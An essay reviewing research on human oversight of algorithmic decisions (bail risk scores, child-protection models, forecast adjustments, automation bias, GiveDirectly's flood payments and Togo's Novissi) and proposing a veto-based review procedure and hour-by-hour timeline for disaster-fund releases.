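*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell good algorithmic output from bad, which research mostly finds they do poorly. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, assign a junior official to check it, and let that official take the blame. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they use the algorithm.

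In American bail courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, and the judge can override its recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' decisions in one large city with those the algorithm alone would have made if it released the same share of defendants. The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin.

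The remaining tenth beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than the others, but in a survey they gave more weight to relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, such as a defendant's mental health and finances. The weaker judges overreacted to striking events, and detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of someone arrested for a violent offence while on release. In *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that the study covered only 62 judges, so the better group is about six people. A disaster reviewer would probably find it harder to become that good, because a bail judge sees defendants all the time, while a typical framework triggers once in three to five years.

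Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the first randomised trial of risk scores in a working court. Across 1,891 cases, providing the score did not significantly change the error rate. The trial involved a single judge, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have done better. A model there scores reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and workers decide which to investigate. A software fault gave some families the wrong score, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers partly corrected for it. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60 per cent of cases, compared with around 30 per cent of other cases in that range. They were worse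 at spotting scores that were too high, investigating 57 per cent of the cases that the fault had wrongly put in the top band, compared with 66 per cent of all cases displayed there.

The workers could still open the family's records and hear what the caller had reported, and they had learned the job before they started using the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped. Their finding applies well to trigger confirmation, since a technician who can read the gauge directly may catch a corrupted input without suspecting the software. It is a poor guide to release approval, where the official has to guess which of several sound forecasts will be false alarms.

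In two randomised trials, a risk score helped people who were already making the decision. Grimon and Mills gave teams of about five child-protection workers a score in some of 4,681 cases. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report fewer later referrals for maltreatment in a similar trial with 4,752 referrals (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026).

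Funds with automatic triggers raise the reverse question of whether to add a person to a rule that can run without one. Grimon and Mills couldn't test this directly, because leaving the decision to the algorithm was legally and practically impossible, but by their estimates the teams with a score probably did better than the score alone would have. They attribute this to information that the workers had and the model didn't, and possibly to the group discussion. A disaster reviewer working alone from the same forecast as the trigger would have neither advantage.

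Company forecasters overrule their models far more often. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies whose staff adjusted the computer's figures by hand (*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, 2009). In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large changes helped most, small ones often reduced accuracy, and raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it. An earlier article on this research, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), put the average gain in those three companies at 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of those companies' upward changes went in the wrong direction.

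The fourth company, a retailer, seemed to be making its forecasts much worse. Fildes and Goodwin then found that its staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent empty shelves rather than how much would sell. A disaster official can make the same kind of mistake by judging whether a flood will be serious when the procedure requires them only to check that the reading is correct.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found similarly weak results in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. They analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments helped for only just over half of products. They also found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

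Fildes and Goodwin suspect that large changes to a forecast work better because they take courage, so people make them only with good reason. A fund can get some of the same effect by requiring a signed, written reason for every refusal. Their finding that lowering a forecast works better than raising it probably doesn't apply to emergency funds. Sales forecasters tend to be optimistic, so their downward corrections are usually realistic, but an official who fears blame for a false alarm already leans towards refusing.

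### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias means accepting a system's output without examining it. Someone may act on a wrong alert or overlook a problem because no alert came. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good output, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

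De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, such as whether a cockpit has a fault. Most work on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts, where any model will sometimes be wrong. If this pattern holds for disaster funds, a technician confirming a trigger is more likely to accept a bad reading, while an official approving a release is more likely to reject a good forecast, especially after a false alarm the year before. Consistent with this pattern, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign in their review that judges rely too much on risk scores.

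According to research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the best remedy for automation bias is to make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, though they liked this design less. A disaster reviewer can apply both ideas by writing down what an upstream gauge shows before opening the model's forecast.

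Giving the reviewer more time may not help by itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias seems to vary with the task. Better models can also make people less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters working with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. To keep its staff alert, a fund can plant errors in its drills rather than buy a worse flood forecast.

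A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, bail judges made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more often in marginal cases, apparently because the recommendation reduced their liability for mistakes. A written trigger could similarly protect an official who is afraid to release money before a flood.

### Google's forecasts and GiveDirectly's payments

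Machine learning can help a fund predict where a disaster will strike or choose whom to pay. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, used it to predict where floods would strike in Kogi State, Nigeria, in 2024. Google's Flood Hub forecast the river, and a partner, JBA, turned such forecasts into maps of the land likely to flood. The threshold was a forecast that 20 per cent of a community's area would flood. GiveDirectly checked the forecasts daily against residents' observations of water levels and past floods. It had enrolled 38,000 people in advance and paid 3,250 of them early.

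The model therefore estimated which land would flood, while people set the 20 per cent, enrolled the recipients and compared the forecast with what residents saw. Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026) describes the forecasts and local knowledge as together determining when to send cash. This leaves open whether a resident's report could stop or start a payment. A written procedure should specify that.

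According to Ya Libnan, GiveDirectly paid people between 29 August and 6 October, 15 to 53 days before the floods peaked on 21 October. But Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, say that Google's models predict river floods only up to seven days ahead. GiveDirectly may have acted on forecasts of earlier, local floods, or on longer-range information. To judge the trigger, an auditor would need to know how many of the paid communities flooded soon afterwards, and how many unpaid communities flooded.

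The errors GiveDirectly describes come from its 2022 pilot, which had enrolled too few people and could pay only after major flooding. These were failures of preparation that no reviewer could have fixed on the day. NetHope's *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly* (2025) also stresses continuous calibration to keep the forecasts matched to actual conditions.

A second source matters most where records are sparse. Huynh and Kiang (2023) warn in *AI for Anticipatory Action* that models may fail in conditions absent from their training data, and that the regions most vulnerable to disasters often have the poorest data. The news site Context reports that a related project by the International Rescue Committee and GiveDirectly in Adamawa and Kogi uses data from both national authorities and Flood Hub. A reviewer can then check one source against the other, provided they don't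 rely on the same gauges.

### Togo's payments based on phone data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's Novissi programme used machine learning to rank people by poverty, based on their mobile-phone data, and aimed to reach the poorest 29 per cent. People set the budget and the target group, and the ranking determined who within the programme's reach qualified. In the rural evaluation summarised in *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), the model selected 47 per cent of the target group, and 53 per cent of the people it selected were outside that group.

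Choosing at random would have missed 71 per cent of the poorest, and the government's geographic options would have missed 55 to 67 per cent. A full poverty test based on household characteristics would have missed about 37 per cent, but Togo lacked the registry needed for one. Although the model missed more than half of the poorest, it was a reasonable choice given the alternatives.

A reviewer who went through the list of selected people could have removed some who were better off, but would not have seen people the model had missed. To find them, staff have to look beyond the list, by visiting a random sample of homes or taking complaints. This is more important when the model uses phone data, because it can't rank someone who has no phone.

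Nowak proposes that software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. This is harder when money is short, because anyone ranked too low to be paid has in effect been rejected. A person would have to review every case near the cut-off, which is possible over several months but not after a flood warning. At two minutes a name, reviewing 15,000 households takes 500 hours, or just over two days for ten people working around the clock.

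A fund should therefore separate reviewing recipients from approving a release. Approving a release involves answering one question about a river, and only after the warning. Reviewing recipients involves thousands of questions about households, and most of the answers don't depend on the forecast, so staff can check the lists before the season and handle complaints afterwards.

### What the law requires

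The European Union's AI Act covers the choice of recipients more clearly than the release of money to an area. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of these systems. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises it, the overseer must understand the system's limits, monitor it and be able to override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign someone to this task.

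A ministry in the EU that ranked households by phone data would fall under these rules. A charity choosing among its own recipients would fall under them only if it acted for a public authority, as Nowak points out. A flood forecast that releases money to a district doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility, so this category probably doesn't cover it. The Act also applies mainly to organisations based in the EU and systems whose output people use there, which leaves out most schemes run by governments elsewhere.

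The Act became law in 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so a fund should confirm which date applies.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Green lists similar default bans in Kenya and South Africa, and safeguards in Uganda. Losing a cash payment just before a flood could well count as a significant effect for a poor household. But these rules seem unlikely to cover a release of funds to an area, because it involves no decision about a particular person.

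Green warns that an agency can technically comply with such laws by using a reviewer who approves everything. The UK's data-protection regulator has said that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22. But a fund mostly has to set its own standard for releasing money to an area.

### A specification for the release check

The procedure below is for a reviewer with a veto.

| Part of the procedure | What to write down |
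|---|---|
| Independent information | An upstream gauge, the national forecaster's bulletin and a call to a field officer. The reviewer records the first two before opening the model's forecast. |
| Grounds for a veto | A false reading, the wrong place or date, or an active fraud investigation or legal bar affecting the agency due to be paid. |
| Deadline | Six hours after the alert, including nights and weekends. |
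| Default | The money goes out. |
| Deputy | A named person with the same access, who takes over if the reviewer hasn't answered within an hour. |
| Rehearsals | Drills on past forecasts, some with planted errors and some without. |
| Written reason | The ground for the veto, the evidence and the time. For a release, the readings the reviewer checked. |
| Audit | A yearly comparison of every release and veto with the evidence at the time and with what the river did. |

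Rehearsals also let a fund measure how good its reviewers are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training with cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm anyone's career. Suppose a fund plants five errors a year. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of such errors has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least three of the five, compared with 6 per cent for a reviewer who catches 20 per cent. After a year of drills, the fund can therefore tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, which would take decades with real releases. If the drills also include sound forecasts, the fund can make a first estimate of r and w in the review formula.

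The drills should look like real alerts, and the reviewer shouldn't know when they will happen. An announced drill would measure how people check when they expect an error.

Auditing a disaster reviewer is easier than auditing a judge, because a gauge records a flood whether or not the fund paid out, while nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The auditor should still judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, since a careless veto can turn out to be right by luck. Releases need the same scrutiny as vetoes. If the reviewer approved ten releases without ever recording a gauge reading, the fund has no check, even if all ten floods came.

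A fund also has to make sure people keep these records. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed collected this information effectively. A form that requires a reason and a gauge reading for every veto would help.

### Five days' warning, hour by hour

Suppose a forecast crosses its threshold at 06:00 on a Monday and the flood is due at 06:00 on Saturday. The agencies have signed agreements and a checked list of 15,000 households, and they need 72 hours after the funds are released to pay everyone. That leaves 48 of the 120 hours for everything else.

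| Hour | Time | Reviewer | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 06:00 | The alert reaches the reviewer and the deputy. | Staff start confirming phone numbers and accounts. |
| 1 | 07:00 | The reviewer has answered, or the deputy takes over. | Account checks continue. |
| 1–2 | 07:00–08:00 | Reads the upstream gauge and national bulletin, and records both. | Field staff report closed roads. |
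| 2–3 | 08:00–09:00 | Opens the forecast and checks the station, date and units. | Staff plan other routes. |
| 3–5 | 09:00–11:00 | Calls the field officer and checks for fraud cases or legal bars. | Account checks continue. |
| 5–6 | 11:00–12:00 | Records the checks, or enters a veto with a reason. | Staff prepare the payment files. |
| 6 | 12:00 | The veto period ends. | The money goes out and payments begin. |
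| 78 | Thursday 12:00 | | The last households have their cash. |
| 120 | Saturday 06:00 | | The flood is due. |

The last households have their money 42 hours before the flood. If the account checks are part of the 72 hours, the review may add no delay. The reviewer can't make a fully independent judgement, since the alert reveals that the model has forecast a flood, but the gauge reading is on record before the forecast can influence it.

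Suppose the reviewer finds that the upstream gauge is low but the model used a value ten times too high. That is a false reading, so the reviewer enters a veto, and a technician outside the government confirms it. Without that confirmation, the veto would lapse at hour 30, and the last households would have their cash by hour 102, still 18 hours before the flood.

If the field officer reports a closed road, the reviewer tells the agencies and lets the release of funds go ahead. The reviewer also lets it go ahead if they merely doubt that the flood will be bad.

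Suppose the forecast crosses the threshold at 18:00 on a Friday, and neither the reviewer nor the deputy answers. Under a veto rule, the money still goes out at midnight. If the fund required approval and nobody answered until 09:00 on Monday, approval would take 63 hours, and the last households would get their cash 15 hours after the flood.

A false reading that evening would also release the money. The fund can reduce this risk by automatically holding the release for up to 12 hours if two gauges disagree by more than a set amount. This gives a technician on call time to check the readings. If nobody does, the money goes out when the hold ends, and the households still have it 36 hours before the flood.

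Nobody reviews all 15,000 names during the five days. The payment system can hold back duplicate accounts while paying everyone else, and staff can settle those cases afterwards, along with complaints from households left off the list.
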